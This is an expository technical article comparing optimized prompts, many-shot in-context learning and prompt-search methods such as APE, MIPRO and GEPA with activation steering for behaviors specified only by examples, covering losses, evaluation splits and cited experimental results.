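# Optimized prompts for behavior defined by examples, compared with activation steering

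## Targets defined by examples, and the ways to reach them

A language model is a program that continues a text, one small piece at a time. People who want a particular behavior from it usually write a request, or prompt, such as an instruction to answer in one sentence, reply in German, or flatter the reader. This works when the behavior has a good description, but some behaviors have none. An editor may recognize a magazine's house style in any paragraph and have two hundred such paragraphs on file, yet be unable to write instructions that would let a stranger produce it. The paragraphs are then the best specification of the style. An *example-defined target* is a behavior that sample inputs and outputs can specify but a verbal description can't adequately capture.

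Two families of methods use such samples to change a model's behavior without changing its weights (the numbers learned in training). The first finds an *optimized prompt* by scoring candidates against the target examples. This prompt may consist of ordinary words, strings no person would write, or trained vectors that stand in for words. The second, *activation steering*, changes the model's internal states during a run, usually by adding a vector that researchers normally compute from examples. Because both can work from the same examples, either can be tried on a behavior that nobody can describe. The two approaches also share most of their components.

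### Examples, descriptions and scores

Examples only narrow down which behavior is intended, whereas a description names it. *Task Ambiguity in Humans and Language Models* (Tamkin, Handa et al., 2022) introduces a benchmark built around this difference, using sentences that each carry two features. If "The duck is in the canyon" is labeled X and "The researcher is in the museum" is labeled Y, the rule could concern animals or outdoor locations. An instruction would resolve the ambiguity, and so would a third labeled example that has only one of these features, such as a duck in a museum. People and models were given up to twenty labeled examples, by which point the intended rule was almost certain. These tasks were deliberately simple, whereas a writing style has no short list of candidate rules. Any finite set of writing samples also fits behaviors that nobody intended, since the samples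 may all happen to be short or about food.

But examples need less common ground than words do. Sumers, Ho and Griffiths (2020), in *Show or Tell?*, tested this on people. A learner moved a robot around a screen to collect objects worth between −10 and 10 points, and between rounds a teacher helped, either by chat message or by playing the level while the learner watched. Some teachers saw the same shapes and colors as the learner, and others saw only the point values. With a shared view, mean scores were similar, at 100 for chat and 98 for demonstration. When the teacher saw only point values, the mean score for chat fell to 59, the same as for players with no teacher, while demonstration scored 105. Demonstration was less precise, though. The most valuable objects were circles of one color, and only learners who had chat messages from a teacher with the full view valued that combination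 correctly. Those who watched demonstrations tended to favor circles in general. These results apply to language models only by analogy. But a person and a model may well categorize text differently, and if they do, the mismatch would probably harm examples less than words, though examples would leave more doubt about how broadly they apply.

A third way to specify a behavior is with a score, a function that assigns a number to any output. A score can rate responses that resemble none of the examples, but it doesn't show what a good response looks like. Scores and examples can be converted into one another to some extent. Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025), in *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, wanted responses that were more probable under Google's large model Gemini than a reference response. They sampled many answers from Gemini, kept those that beat the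 reference by a set margin, and used them as examples for a much smaller model, Gemma-3-4B-IT. The target has an English definition, but a writer can't tell from it which words to choose, so for practical purposes the examples define the target. Converting examples into a score is more common, and only requires measuring how probable the model makes them.

### What the model computes

A model first splits text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary $\mathcal{V}$. Each token has an *embedding*, a vector of $d$ numbers that the model's first layer takes as input. *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* (Mishra, Khashabi and Liu, 2026) describes the remaining steps. The vectors pass through $L$ layers, and each layer computes a new vector of length $d$ at every token position. The vector at a given layer and position is an *activation*. Each layer adds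 its result to the vector it received, and steering usually intervenes on this running sum, called the "residual stream". The model uses the last layer's activation at each position to compute a probability for every token in $\mathcal{V}$ as the next one.

Positions exchange information through *attention*. At each layer, the model assigns every position a set of weights over itself and earlier positions, then mixes in information from those positions according to the weights. A prompt influences the response because later positions attend to the activations its tokens produce. With ordinary text, the input at each position must be one of the vocabulary's embeddings, which are a finite set of points in a $d$-dimensional space. Some of the methods below drop this restriction.

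The probability of a whole response $y$ to an input $x$ is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each conditioned on the input and on the tokens already written:

$$P(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{|y|} p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

### The data and the two losses

Each example is a pair $(x, y)$ of an input and an output that shows the behavior. Many methods also use a contrasting output $y^-$ that lacks it, and Im and Li (2025), in *A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods*, write the dataset as triples $(x, y^+, y^-)$. The source of the contrasting output can affect what a method learns. Hewitt and colleagues used the model's own default response to the same question. *AXBENCH* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark that compares ways of controlling a model on 500 concepts, used 144 examples per concept, half positive and half negative, with separately sampled instructions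 for each half. GPT-4o-mini wrote the positive responses and the model under study wrote the negative ones, so a method that learns from this contrast may also pick up general differences between the two models' writing.

Fitting needs a loss, a number that falls as the model's behavior approaches the target. Let $\phi$ stand for whatever the procedure fits, whether a prompt or a vector, and let $p_\phi$ be the model's next-token probabilities with $\phi$ in place. The *negative log-likelihood* of $N$ target examples is

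$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{NLL}}(\phi) = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{1}{|y_i|}\sum_{t=1}^{|y_i|}\log p_\phi(y_{i,t}\mid x_i, y_{i,<t})$$

If a two-token target gets probabilities of 0.5 and 0.25, its loss is $-(\ln 0.5 + \ln 0.25)/2 \approx 1.04$. The loss would be zero if the model gave each target token a probability of 1. This per-token average can also be used to train a steering vector, as *On Reasoning Correctness Directions* (2026) does with the model's weights frozen. One of the steering methods in AxBench also trains its vector to make the positive responses more probable.

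The other loss compares whole distributions. Suppose a reference distribution $q$ is available at each position, for instance from the same model with all of the examples in its context, or from a steered copy of it. The *KL divergence* from that reference is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{KL}}(\phi) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{1}{|y_i|}\sum_{t=1}^{|y_i|}\sum_{w\in\mathcal{V}} q(w\mid x_i, y_{i,<t})\,\log\frac{q(w\mid x_i, y_{i,<t})}{p_\phi(w\mid x_i, y_{i,<t})}$$

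The KL divergence equals zero only when the two distributions agree at every position. If $q$ puts all of its probability on the token that occurs in the example, the KL divergence reduces to the negative log-likelihood. Otherwise it carries more information per position, because it also depends on which other tokens would have been acceptable and to what degree. But someone must supply $q$. A file of sample paragraphs contains no probabilities, so a person who has only the file starts with the negative log-likelihood.

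### The steering vector

The commonest steering vector needs no training. Run the model on the positive and the negative examples, record the activations $h$ at one layer, and subtract one average from the other:

$$v = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{D}_+|}\sum_{i\in\mathcal{D}_+} h_i \;-\; \frac{1}{|\mathcal{D}_-|}\sum_{j\in\mathcal{D}_-} h_j$$

During generation, steering replaces the activation $h$ at that layer with $h + \alpha v$. $\alpha$ sets the strength, and a negative $\alpha$ pushes the model away from the behavior. Papers differ in which tokens' activations they use. In *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025), Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues record the activation at the last token of each input, while Wu and colleagues average over all tokens. The names for $v$ and $\alpha$ also vary, and *Towards Steering without Sacrifice* (2026) calls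 them the steering direction and the steering factor.

Im and Li prove that, for paired examples, this difference is the vector $v$ that minimizes $\mathbb{E}\,\|h_+ - h_- - v\|^2$, the expected squared distance between a shifted negative activation and its positive partner. Setting the derivative with respect to $v$ to zero gives $v = \mathbb{E}[h_+ - h_-]$, the mean difference, because a mean minimizes squared error. The objective measures only distances between activations at one layer and has no term for what the model then writes, so a vector that is optimal in this sense may still do poorly on the negative log-likelihood of the target outputs. The theorem also doesn't determine $\alpha$ for a particular use. Wu and colleagues found that a larger steering factor steadily reduced how well responses addressed the instruction, for every method they tested, so someone has to tune it.

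### Five routes, from text to activations

The ways to reach an example-defined target form a rough order, according to how far they depart from ordinary text.

1. A *many-shot prompt* places dozens to hundreds of the target examples, unchanged, in front of the new input.
2. A searched instruction is the readable request that scored best against the examples among many that a procedure proposed.
3. Token-by-token search replaces single tokens with others from the vocabulary, often with gradients to suggest the replacements, and keeps whatever string scores better, readable or not.
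4. A *soft prompt* is a sequence of vectors that gradient descent trains directly and that enter the model in place of token embeddings.
5. A steering vector leaves the input alone and shifts the activations at one or more layers.

Routes 1 to 3 all yield *hard prompts*, which consist of tokens from the vocabulary, so anyone with a text box can use them. Routes 4 and 5 require access to the model's internals. Ostermann, Gurgurov and colleagues (2026), in *From Weights to Activations*, sort the methods differently. They separate changes to the input from changes to the activations, and they group soft prompts with light forms of fine-tuning because soft prompts need gradient-based training. The result of one route can also be used in another. *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (2026) starts from optimized suffixes, one for each of 30 prompts, that get the small open model Gemma-2-2B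 to produce German, then converts their effect on the activations into a steering vector.

### Measuring how close a method comes

Raw scores are hard to compare across behaviors, since one behavior may call for a word count and another for a rating out of ten. Hewitt and colleagues therefore report the share of the distance that a method covers between the model's default behavior and the target examples. This is the *gap closed*:

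$$\text{gap closed} = \frac{\text{score reached} - \text{base score}}{\text{score of the target examples} - \text{base score}}$$

In a hypothetical example, a judge rates the unmodified model's responses at 2.0 for some style, the target examples at 8.0, and the model's responses with an optimized prompt at 6.5. The gap closed is $(6.5 - 2.0)/(8.0 - 2.0) = 0.75$, or 75%. The formula also works for quantities that should fall. If the default response has 40 sentences, the examples have 2, and the prompted model's response has 11.5, the gap closed is $(11.5 - 40)/(2 - 40)$, again 0.75.

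Hewitt and colleagues used it to test a very short soft prompt. They added one new word to Gemma for each concept and trained only that word's embedding. Over seven concepts, the new words closed 92% of the gap on average, ranging from 36% for long answers to 105% for short ones. These results came from a loss that also pushed the model away from the contrasting outputs. With negative log-likelihood alone, the average was 70%. Most of the difference came from a few concepts. For answers that overuse the word "like", the plain loss closed 30% of the gap and the contrastive loss 103%, while for deliberately wrong answers the plain loss did slightly better.

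A written description of the wrong-answer concept reached 127%, which means that the judge found the responses more thoroughly wrong than the examples. If the aim is to match the examples, a value above 100% overshoots it.

A deeper difficulty with example-defined targets is that the measure requires a score, and the usual scorer is another language model that works from a description of the concept. Hewitt and colleagues could use one for flattery because flattery has a name. Without a description, the score could come from, for example, people who compare the new outputs with real ones, or the probability the model assigns to target outputs it has not yet seen. That probability is easy to compute but indirect, because a model can assign high probability to good responses it is shown and still write poor ones. *On Reasoning Correctness Directions* allows for this by using the loss to choose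 its vector and then testing whether the answers improve when the model generates new responses.

### Fitting, selection and held-out examples

A fair test divides the target examples into three separate sets. *Fitting examples* go into the prompt or determine the vector. *Selection examples* are used to choose which of several instructions to keep, which layer to steer, or what value of $\alpha$ to use. *Held-out examples* are used only to compute the reported score. Im and Li, for example, choose a multiplier from six values between 0.5 and 3 on a validation set and report results on a separate test set.

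People are tempted to skip the second set, since picking a single number hardly feels like training. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that fourteen settings of $\alpha$ each succeed on any given instruction half the time, and that we use five instructions to choose among them. If the outcomes are independent, the chance that at least one setting succeeds on all five is about 36%, but that setting's success rate on new instructions will still be one half. The risk is greater in a prompt search, which tries more candidates. With 200 prompts that also succeed half the time, the chance rises to 99.8%.

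A fair comparison also gives each method the same use of the first two sets, but published comparisons have given steering more. In AxBench, each trained steering method had 144 examples per concept, and its strength was chosen from fourteen values on five instructions and tested on five others. A language model wrote the competing prompt from a verbal description of the concept, without the examples or a similar selection step. Such prompts still often beat steering, though *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) reports steering level or slightly ahead on personality traits. Later work has kept this unequal setup. *Towards Steering without Sacrifice* puts a written request for the concept in front of the instruction, and *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (2026) reuses the AxBench template, which has a slot for the concept.

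Nobody can fill in that slot when the target is defined by examples, so the standard baseline disappears. Steering then wins by default unless the prompt can also be optimized on the examples. Does steering keep an advantage when prompting gets the same examples and the same tuning?

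## Putting the examples in the prompt

The simplest way to give prompting the same examples as steering is to put them in the prompt and let the model continue the pattern. Researchers call this in-context learning and call each example a "shot", so a prompt with many examples is a many-shot prompt. This method needs no search or training, so an optimized prompt is worth the trouble only if it scores higher. If it scores lower, the search has lost information that the examples contained.

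For years, models could not read enough text to use hundreds of examples. GPT-3 had a limit of 2,048 tokens (*Selecting Demonstrations for Many-Shot In-Context Learning via Gradient Matching*, 2025), which is room for about 34 examples of 60 tokens. In 2024, once models could read 100,000 tokens or more, Agarwal and colleagues made the first systematic study of prompts with hundreds of examples. *AdapShot* (Ou, Guo and colleagues, 2026) cites that study for its substantial gains, while *Beyond Many-Shot Translation* (2026) cites it to caution that the most examples may not give the best result. Also in 2024, Jiang, Irvin and colleagues tested up to almost 2,000 examples that included images, in *Many-Shot In-Context Learning in Multimodal Foundation Models*. That same year, in *In-Context Learning with Long-Context Models*, Bertsch, Ivgi and colleagues had models sort short texts into as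 many as 151 categories. Going from 10 examples to 1,000 raised the accuracy of a long-context version of Llama-2 by 36.8 points on average.

### Building the prompt

Suppose the editor with 200 paragraphs in the house style keeps 40 as selection examples and 40 as held-out examples, leaving 120 for the prompt. Each paragraph is only an output, so somebody has to write the request or rough notes it could have answered, in the format that real requests will have. The remaining decisions are which paragraphs to use, how many, and in what order.

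Choosing examples at random is usually good enough. In *Revisiting In-Context Learning with Long Context Language Models*, Baek and colleagues (2024) tried four other ways of choosing 64 examples, based on similarity to the input, variety or difficulty, with three models on 18 datasets. These beat random choice by a statistically significant margin in only 18 of 216 comparisons, and a few of those would be expected by chance. The choice matters far more when there are few examples. On a set of bank customers' questions, Bertsch and colleagues gained 51.5 points by choosing the most similar example instead of a random one when the prompt held one example, but only 4.9 points when it held 1,500.

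Worked solutions to reasoning problems are an exception. Chung, Liu and colleagues (2026) found in *Many-Shot CoT-ICL* that, for these problems, examples with similar questions did worse than dissimilar or unselected ones, probably because problems that look alike can need different methods.

The order of the examples can also affect accuracy. *Order Matters* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared ten sets of 8 to 28 examples, each in ten orders. Reordering a set changed accuracy by about 2.0 points (one standard deviation), and swapping in a different set changed it by about 2.3. Testing 64 to 128 orders on about 250 labeled examples was enough to find a good one, but an order that suited one dataset was no better than average on another. Few people who define a behavior by examples have 250 to spare for this. The effect tends to shrink as the prompt grows. Bertsch and colleagues found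 that shuffling 1,000 examples changed less than half as many answers as shuffling 10, and Baek and colleagues saw no effect of order. *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (2026) reports no average effect with only twelve examples, even though the model's attention favors the later ones.

Grouping examples by category hurts performance, and with 1,169 examples it lowered one model's score by 25.7 points. Chung and colleagues also found that when examples contain worked reasoning, their order matters more as their number grows. So the editor should shuffle the paragraphs rather than group them by subject, and compare a few shuffles on the selection examples.

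As for the number, the usual practice is to double it until the selection score levels off, then compute the held-out score once. It is worth checking for a decline too. On QNLI, a test of whether a sentence answers a question, Ou and colleagues measured these accuracies for Qwen2.5-7B:

| Examples in the prompt | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.203 |
| 8 | 0.541 |
| 256 | 0.780 |
| 512 | 0.768 |
| 1,024 | 0.667 |

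A coin flip would score about 0.5 on this task, so much of the early gain must come from learning which words count as an answer. The later decline is harder to dismiss. *Unveiling the Learning Mind of Language Models* (2025) describes the same rise and fall in four small models, with a sharp drop beyond 900 examples, and Baek and colleagues saw scores decline as the prompt approached the model's length limit. But on nearly all of their datasets, Bertsch and colleagues found no significant decline. The peak seems to depend on the model and the task, so it has to be measured in each case.

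Ou and colleagues try to find the right number of examples for each input. Their system adds examples in batches, asks the model whether it is confident enough to answer, and stops when the probabilities of "Yes" and "No" differ enough. This raised the QNLI score to 0.825. But the system would also stop if the model firmly answered "No", and it picks the most relevant examples for each input, so it is unclear how much of the gain comes from stopping at the right point.

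### Examples as evidence, steering as a prior

Bigelow and colleagues measured many-shot prompts and steering on the same behaviors. Each of their persona datasets has 1,000 questions asking whether a given statement is something the model would say, and the persona answers Yes to half and No to the rest. The five main datasets cover three dark personality traits and two nihilistic outlooks, which models rarely adopt unprompted. They also tested milder personas, such as an interest in science or music. In the one task without a persona, the model labels financial sentences as positive, neutral or negative, but the examples permute the labels, so the model must learn a new meaning for each word.

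The main models were Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen-2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B. For each one, the experiments varied the number of examples from 0 to 128 and the strength of a mean-difference steering vector, added at the single layer where it worked best. They measured the probability of the target answer, averaged over 100 random draws of examples.

Their explanation starts from Bayes' rule. Let $c$ be the target behavior, $c'$ its absence, and $x$ a prompt with $N$ examples. Then

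$$\log\frac{p(c\mid x)}{p(c'\mid x)} = \log\frac{p(c)}{p(c')} + \log\frac{p(x\mid c)}{p(x\mid c')}$$

The left side is the log-odds of the behavior. The first term on the right is the prior, or how far the model leans toward the behavior before it reads any examples. The second is the evidence from the examples. If every example counted equally, the evidence would grow in proportion to $N$. In practice later examples add less, and earlier studies found that the loss on the $n$-th example falls roughly as a power of $n$. If example $n$ contributes $A n^{-\beta}$, with $\beta$ between 0 and 1, the sum over $N$ examples is about

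$$\int_0^N A n^{-\beta}\,dn = \frac{A}{1-\beta}N^{1-\beta} = \gamma N^{1-\beta}$$

Steering enters through the other term. Assume that the model represents the behavior as a direction $v$ in its activations, and that the log-odds rise linearly as an activation moves along $v$. Adding $\alpha v$ then adds a fixed amount $k\alpha$ to the log-odds, whatever the prompt contains. Because this amount doesn't depend on the examples, Bigelow and colleagues treat it as a change to the prior. With $b$ for the log-odds before any examples or steering, the whole model is

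$$\log\frac{p(c\mid x)}{p(c'\mid x)} = k\alpha + b + \gamma N^{1-\beta}$$

(The paper writes $m$ for the steering factor and $\alpha$ for the exponent.)

The S-shaped curve follows from converting log-odds $z$ into a probability, $1/(1+e^{-z})$. A rise from −6 to −4 only takes the probability from 0.2% to 1.8%, but an equal rise from −1 to 1 takes it from 27% to 73%. Evidence can therefore build up for a long time with little visible effect, until a few more examples seem to switch the behavior on. The switch comes where the log-odds cross zero, at

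$$N^*(\alpha) = \left(-\frac{k\alpha + b}{\gamma}\right)^{1/(1-\beta)}$$

For the permuted sentiment labels, the invented values $b=-4$, $\gamma=0.5$, $\beta=0.5$ and $k=1$ give $N^* = (4/0.5)^2 = 64$ examples without steering. A steering factor of 2 reduces $N^*$ to $(2/0.5)^2 = 16$.

| Examples | Probability without steering | Probability with $\alpha=2$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.8% | 11.9% |
| 4 | 4.7% | 26.9% |
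| 16 | 11.9% | 50.0% |
| 64 | 50.0% | 88.1% |
| 144 | 88.1% | 98.2% |

The vector replaces 48 examples at the 50% mark and 80 at 88.1%, because each additional example has less effect than the last. A factor of −2 would instead raise $N^*$ to 144.

The table also shows a weakness in the rule of stopping when the score levels off. Someone counting successes on a few dozen selection examples could easily miss the increase from 1.8% to 4.7% and stop after four examples, when the score has only begun to rise. The log-probability of the target outputs would show the progress sooner.

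The formula's four constants were fitted separately for each dataset and model, on 725 averages, one for each combination of 29 steering strengths and 25 numbers of examples. To test the fit, about three neighboring strengths were left out at a time and their results predicted. For Llama-3.1-8B, predicted and measured probabilities had an average correlation of 0.98 over the five main datasets, 0.96 for the permuted labels and 0.87 for the milder personas. The predicted switching points $N^*$ correlated with the observed ones at 0.97 for Llama and 0.91 for Qwen.

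These are good fits, but "held-out" here means new steering strengths on a dataset the formula had already been fitted to, not a new behavior. The results are also averages, which the model fits better than raw data, according to the paper. So the experiment supports the shape of the curve and the additivity of the two effects, but it doesn't let anyone calculate in advance how many paragraphs a house style will need. The tasks also differ from writing in a house style, because their target answers are all single words from a short list.

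Additivity also has limits. With very strong steering, the probability of the target answer drifted toward chance even after many examples, and steering had no clear effect on the small model Phi-4-mini. The trade in the table requires a vector that captures the behavior, and such a vector may not exist. In *Comparing Bottom-Up and Top-Down Steering Approaches on In-Context Learning Tasks*, Brumley, Kwon and colleagues (2024) tested two kinds of vector extracted from examples. Vectors built from a few influential attention heads did well on precise tasks such as naming antonyms or capital cities, but poorly on making text less toxic or more positive. Vectors built from contrasting activations across all layers showed the opposite pattern. Brumley and colleagues concluded that neither kind could replace the examples in general. Extracting a vector from a longer prompt does not seem to help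 either. When Bigelow and colleagues computed a vector with several examples in the context and rescaled it to the length of one computed from a single question, it had a weaker effect.

### The cost of a long prompt

Putting 128 examples of 60 tokens each in the prompt adds 7,680 tokens to every call, or 76.8 million tokens a day at 10,000 calls a day. A steering vector adds no tokens and requires only a vector addition at each position where it is applied.

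Caching avoids much of this computation. What the model computes for an example depends only on the example and the text before it, so if every call opens with the same block of examples, the server can process the block once and store the result. Processing a 7,680-token block from scratch takes about 29.5 million comparisons per layer, because each token is compared with all the earlier ones. Once the block is stored, comparing a new 50-token input with it takes only 384,000 per layer. But the model still attends to the block for every token it writes, and the stored result takes up memory. With 1,024 examples, Ou and colleagues ran out of memory on five of the seven datasets they tried with Qwen2.5-7B. In *Steered Generation via Gradient Descent on Sparse Features*, Bhattacharyya and Rooshenas (2025) observed that the small model Phi-3 followed style instructions better with more examples,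 but noted the drawback that more examples need more memory and computation.

Caching also favors a fixed set of examples, because a set chosen separately for each input has to be processed each time. Golchin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Compute-Optimal Many-Shot In-Context Learning*, propose a compromise that keeps a large random set in the cache and adds a few examples similar to each input.

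### When the examples mislead

A model can still learn the wrong feature from a long prompt. *Measuring Inductive Biases of In-Context Learning with Underspecified Demonstrations* (Si, Friedman et al., 2023) gave GPT-3 models examples in which two features predicted the label equally well. The models clearly preferred some features over others. For instance, they tended to follow a text's sentiment rather than its punctuation. Adding an instruction or more meaningful label words often helped, but strong preferences were difficult to overcome, and nobody can write such an instruction when the target is defined by examples.

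More examples of the same kind wouldn't help either, at least on the Bayesian account. If two rules fit every example equally well, the odds between them stay at the prior however large $N$ becomes. Only an example on which the rules disagree, like the duck in the museum, can change those odds.

A model given examples of a writing style may also copy their topic. If most of the editor's paragraphs are restaurant reviews, a model asked for a paragraph about tax might bring in food or write about tax as if reviewing it. A mean-difference vector is less prone to this when its negative examples cover the same topics, because the subtraction cancels whatever the positive and negative examples share. A many-shot prompt involves no subtraction, so its example paragraphs have to vary in subject, and the held-out inputs should include subjects that don't appear in the prompt.

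Finally, examples can make a model worse at the task. In some of the settings in *Revisiting LLMs as Context Engineers* (2026), replacing random examples with ones retrieved from the training problems cut accuracy from 68.10% to 26.50%. The retrieved examples came from harder problems with longer solutions, and the paper attributes the drop to both the length of the context and distraction from the problem being solved. A short instruction would avoid both, if a search could find one that captures what the examples have in common.

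## Searching for a readable instruction

One way to look for such an instruction is to have a language model, called the *proposer*, write it. The proposer reads some of the target examples and suggests an instruction that could have led to them, repeating this until there are a few dozen candidates. The candidate that scores best on other target examples is kept.

With $f(\rho, x, y)$ for the score that an instruction $\rho$ earns on one example, the search looks for

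$$\rho^{*} = \arg\max_{\rho}\ \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} f(\rho, x_i, y_i)$$

The search can't try every possible string, so its result depends on which instructions the proposer writes and on what $f$ measures. Both cause problems when the target behavior has no description.

### From APE to MIPROv2

*Large Language Models Are Human-Level Prompt Engineers* (Zhou, Muresanu and colleagues, 2022) introduced APE (Automatic Prompt Engineer), which follows this recipe closely. APE tests every candidate on a small random subset of the examples, then tests only the high-scoring ones on more examples. On 24 simple language tasks, with five input-output pairs for each, InstructGPT scored an average of 0.810 with APE's instructions and 0.749 with instructions written by people. Zhou and colleagues also had a model rewrite the best candidates over several rounds, but the top instruction tended to stay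 the same, so they left this step out by default.

Later methods gave the proposer more information. ProTeGi (2023) uses a model to write a critique of the current prompt's errors and edit the prompt accordingly, and it keeps several of the best prompts for the next round. OPRO (2023) gives the proposer earlier instructions with their scores and prompts it to write a better one. Opsahl-Ong, Ryan and colleagues (2024) presented MIPRO in *Optimizing Instructions and Demonstrations for Multi-Stage Language Model Programs*. MIPRO searches over instructions and examples together. It writes instructions from a summary of the data, collects examples from successful runs, and fits a statistical model to predict which combinations will score well. Opsahl-Ong and colleagues found that good examples were often essential for the largest gains, while instructions mattered more on tasks with conditional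 rules. MIPRO's successor, MIPROv2, became a standard baseline.

### How GEPA revises an instruction

*GEPA* (Genetic-Pareto; Agrawal, Tan and colleagues, 2025) also relies on written criticism but chooses which prompt to revise by a different rule. For a system with one prompt, it works as follows.

1. Score the starting instruction on every selection example and put it in a pool.
2. Choose an instruction from the pool as the parent.
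3. Run the parent on a minibatch, a few fitting examples drawn at random, and record the outputs, the scores and any comments from the evaluator. Agrawal and colleagues used minibatches of three.
4. Show this record to a language model and ask for a revised instruction that includes specific facts about the task and any strategy that would carry over to new inputs.
5. Run the revision on the same three examples and discard it unless its average score beats the parent's.
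6. Score a surviving revision on every selection example and add it to the pool.

Steps 2 to 6 repeat until the budget runs out. GEPA then returns the instruction with the best average on the selection examples.

Always revising the instruction with the best average tends to get the search stuck, so in step 2 GEPA looks at each selection example separately. It finds which instructions score highest on that example, removes any that another instruction matches or beats everywhere, and draws a parent from the rest. An instruction's chance of being drawn is proportional to the number of examples on which it leads. These instructions form the *Pareto front*. Here is an invented pool of three instructions and four examples:

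| Instruction | Ex. 1 | Ex. 2 | Ex. 3 | Ex. 4 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.70 |
| B | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.40 |
| C | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.80 |

GEPA would revise A three times out of four and B otherwise, because B does something right on the fourth example that A does not. It would never revise C, which does not have the top score on any example, but it would return C if the budget ran out now.

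An optional merge step can combine improvements from two versions of a system that has several prompts. If both versions descend from the same ancestor, and one has improved the first prompt while the other has improved the second, the merged system uses both improved prompts. This step doesn't apply when an editor is fitting a single house-style prompt.

### What GEPA achieves

Agrawal and colleagues tested GEPA on six tasks. HotpotQA asks questions whose answers draw on several Wikipedia articles, and HoVer asks for the articles needed to check a claim. IFBench tests precise constraints on the output, PUPA tests whether a system can use an outside model without leaking private details, and the last two are mathematics tests. These are the test scores for two models:

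| Task | Qwen3 8B: start | MIPROv2 | GEPA | GPT-4.1 Mini: start | MIPROv2 | GEPA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 42.33 | 55.33 | 62.33 | 38.00 | 58.00 | 69.00 |
| HoVer | 35.33 | 47.33 | 52.33 | 46.33 | 48.33 | 51.67 |
| IFBench | 36.90 | 36.22 | 38.61 | 47.79 | 49.15 | 52.72 |
| PUPA | 80.82 | 81.55 | 91.85 | 78.57 | 83.37 | 94.47 |
| AIME-2025 | 27.33 | 20.00 | 32.00 | 49.33 | 51.33 | 59.33 |
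| LiveBench-Math | 48.70 | 46.60 | 51.95 | 58.20 | 61.84 | 64.13 |
| Average | 45.23 | 47.84 | 54.85 | 53.03 | 58.67 | 65.22 |

With Qwen3 8B, GEPA also beat reinforcement learning, which adjusted the model's weights over 24,000 scored runs and reached an average of 48.91. GEPA used between about 1,800 and 7,100 runs per task and lost only on AIME. Much of GEPA's gain came from how it chose which instruction to revise. On four of the tasks, it gained 12.44 points on average, but only 6.05 when it always revised the best instruction so far. Instructions fitted to Qwen3 8B also raised GPT-4.1 Mini's average by 9.00 points.

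GEPA spends most of its runs on selection examples, because it tests every revision that passes step 5 on all of them. *Explore More, Validate Less* (2026) reduces the number of these full tests from 30 to 20, and its variants lead on seven of ten combinations of model and dataset. Choosing the minibatches more carefully seems to help less. *AdaGEPA* (2026) reports that one such strategy produced better candidates early but didn't consistently improve the final best score.

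Since GEPA picks its winner by score on the selection examples, that score is probably too high. Agrawal and colleagues compared each method's best validation score with its test score and found a smaller gap for GEPA's instructions than for MIPROv2's mixture of instructions and examples. Earlier work had found that examples generalize better, and Agrawal and colleagues suggest that this changed because newer models follow instructions more faithfully. But on IFBench, GEPA with merging lowered Qwen3 8B's score from 36.90 to 28.23. The starting instruction was in the pool throughout, so the winner must have done at least as well as that instruction on the selection examples. It then did much worse on the test, which used kinds of constraints that were absent from the search.

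An independent test had mixed results. Giummarra, Baglieri and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding When Reflective Prompt and Skill Optimization Helps*, ran GEPA with two recent reasoning models. On MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, accuracy rose from 0.828 to 0.904 with Qwen3.8-27B and from 0.852 to 0.908 with DeepSeek V4 Flash. On HotpotQA, GEPA never improved on the starting instruction with Qwen, and DeepSeek's gain of 1.3 points on the selection examples became a loss of 0.8 on the test. Giummarra and colleagues estimate how large a gain luck alone would produce. If $k$ candidates are all no better than the start, the best of them will appear to gain about

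$$\frac{\sigma_\Delta}{\sqrt{n}}\sqrt{2\ln k}$$

where $n$ is the number of selection examples and $\sigma_\Delta$ is the standard deviation, across examples, of the difference between a candidate's score and the start's. For DeepSeek on HotpotQA this came to 3.8 points, well above the 1.3 observed. An editor with 40 selection examples, ten candidates and a $\sigma_\Delta$ of 0.2 should expect about 7 points from luck, and separate runs may end with different instructions.

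### When the proposer has no words for the target

In all of these experiments, somebody could have written a good instruction. For a second set of tests, Zhou and colleagues picked 21 tasks that each had a clear, human-written instruction. GEPA's evaluators also explain each failure in words. On IFBench they list the constraints that a response broke, and on HotpotQA they name the articles that the system still has to find. GEPA turned a one-line HotpotQA prompt into a page of good advice, such as to search for what the first search missed rather than rephrase the question. When errors can be described in words, the search can even recover from a bad starting prompt. *ESPO* (2026) began with deliberately misleading instructions, one of which told the model to lean toward "negative" when classifying tweets. These instructions averaged 31.12% over seven datasets, and GEPA raised the average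 to 70.91%.

With a house style, the evaluator can detect only that a paragraph doesn't resemble the real ones. The proposer has to identify the difference and describe it in a way that changes how another model writes. Scoring can't make up for a weak proposer, since it only selects among the instructions the proposer has written. If one proposal in a thousand would work, the chance that 200 proposals include one that works is only $1 - 0.999^{200} \approx 18\%$. If the proposer can't describe the style, the chance is zero however many examples there are.

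One baseline prompt for imitating personal style, in *Interpreting Style Representations via Style-Eliciting Prompts* (2026), asks the model to match an author's sentence structure, punctuation, idioms and tone. The same instruction could be used for any author, so the model has to learn what is particular to the style from the sample text in the prompt. Samples may not be enough either. *Catch Me If You Can?* (2025) includes five writing samples in the prompt by default and concludes that language models still struggle to imitate everyday authors.

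### A search that never improved on its start

The closest thing to a direct test is a baseline in Hatgis-Kessell, Cheng and colleagues (2026), *Mitigating Social Sycophancy via Pluralistic Preference Optimization*. The paper proposes a training method, PlurPO, to stop models from siding too readily with people who ask for personal advice. About half of the human responses that took an explicit stance endorsed what the person had done, compared with 82.6% of Qwen3-8B's. The baseline used GEPA to search for an instruction under which a judge model would give Qwen's response to each question the same endorsement label as the human response. With 1,000 questions for fitting, another 1,000 for selection, and a limit of about 8,000 scored responses, GEPA found no revision that beat the starting instruction.

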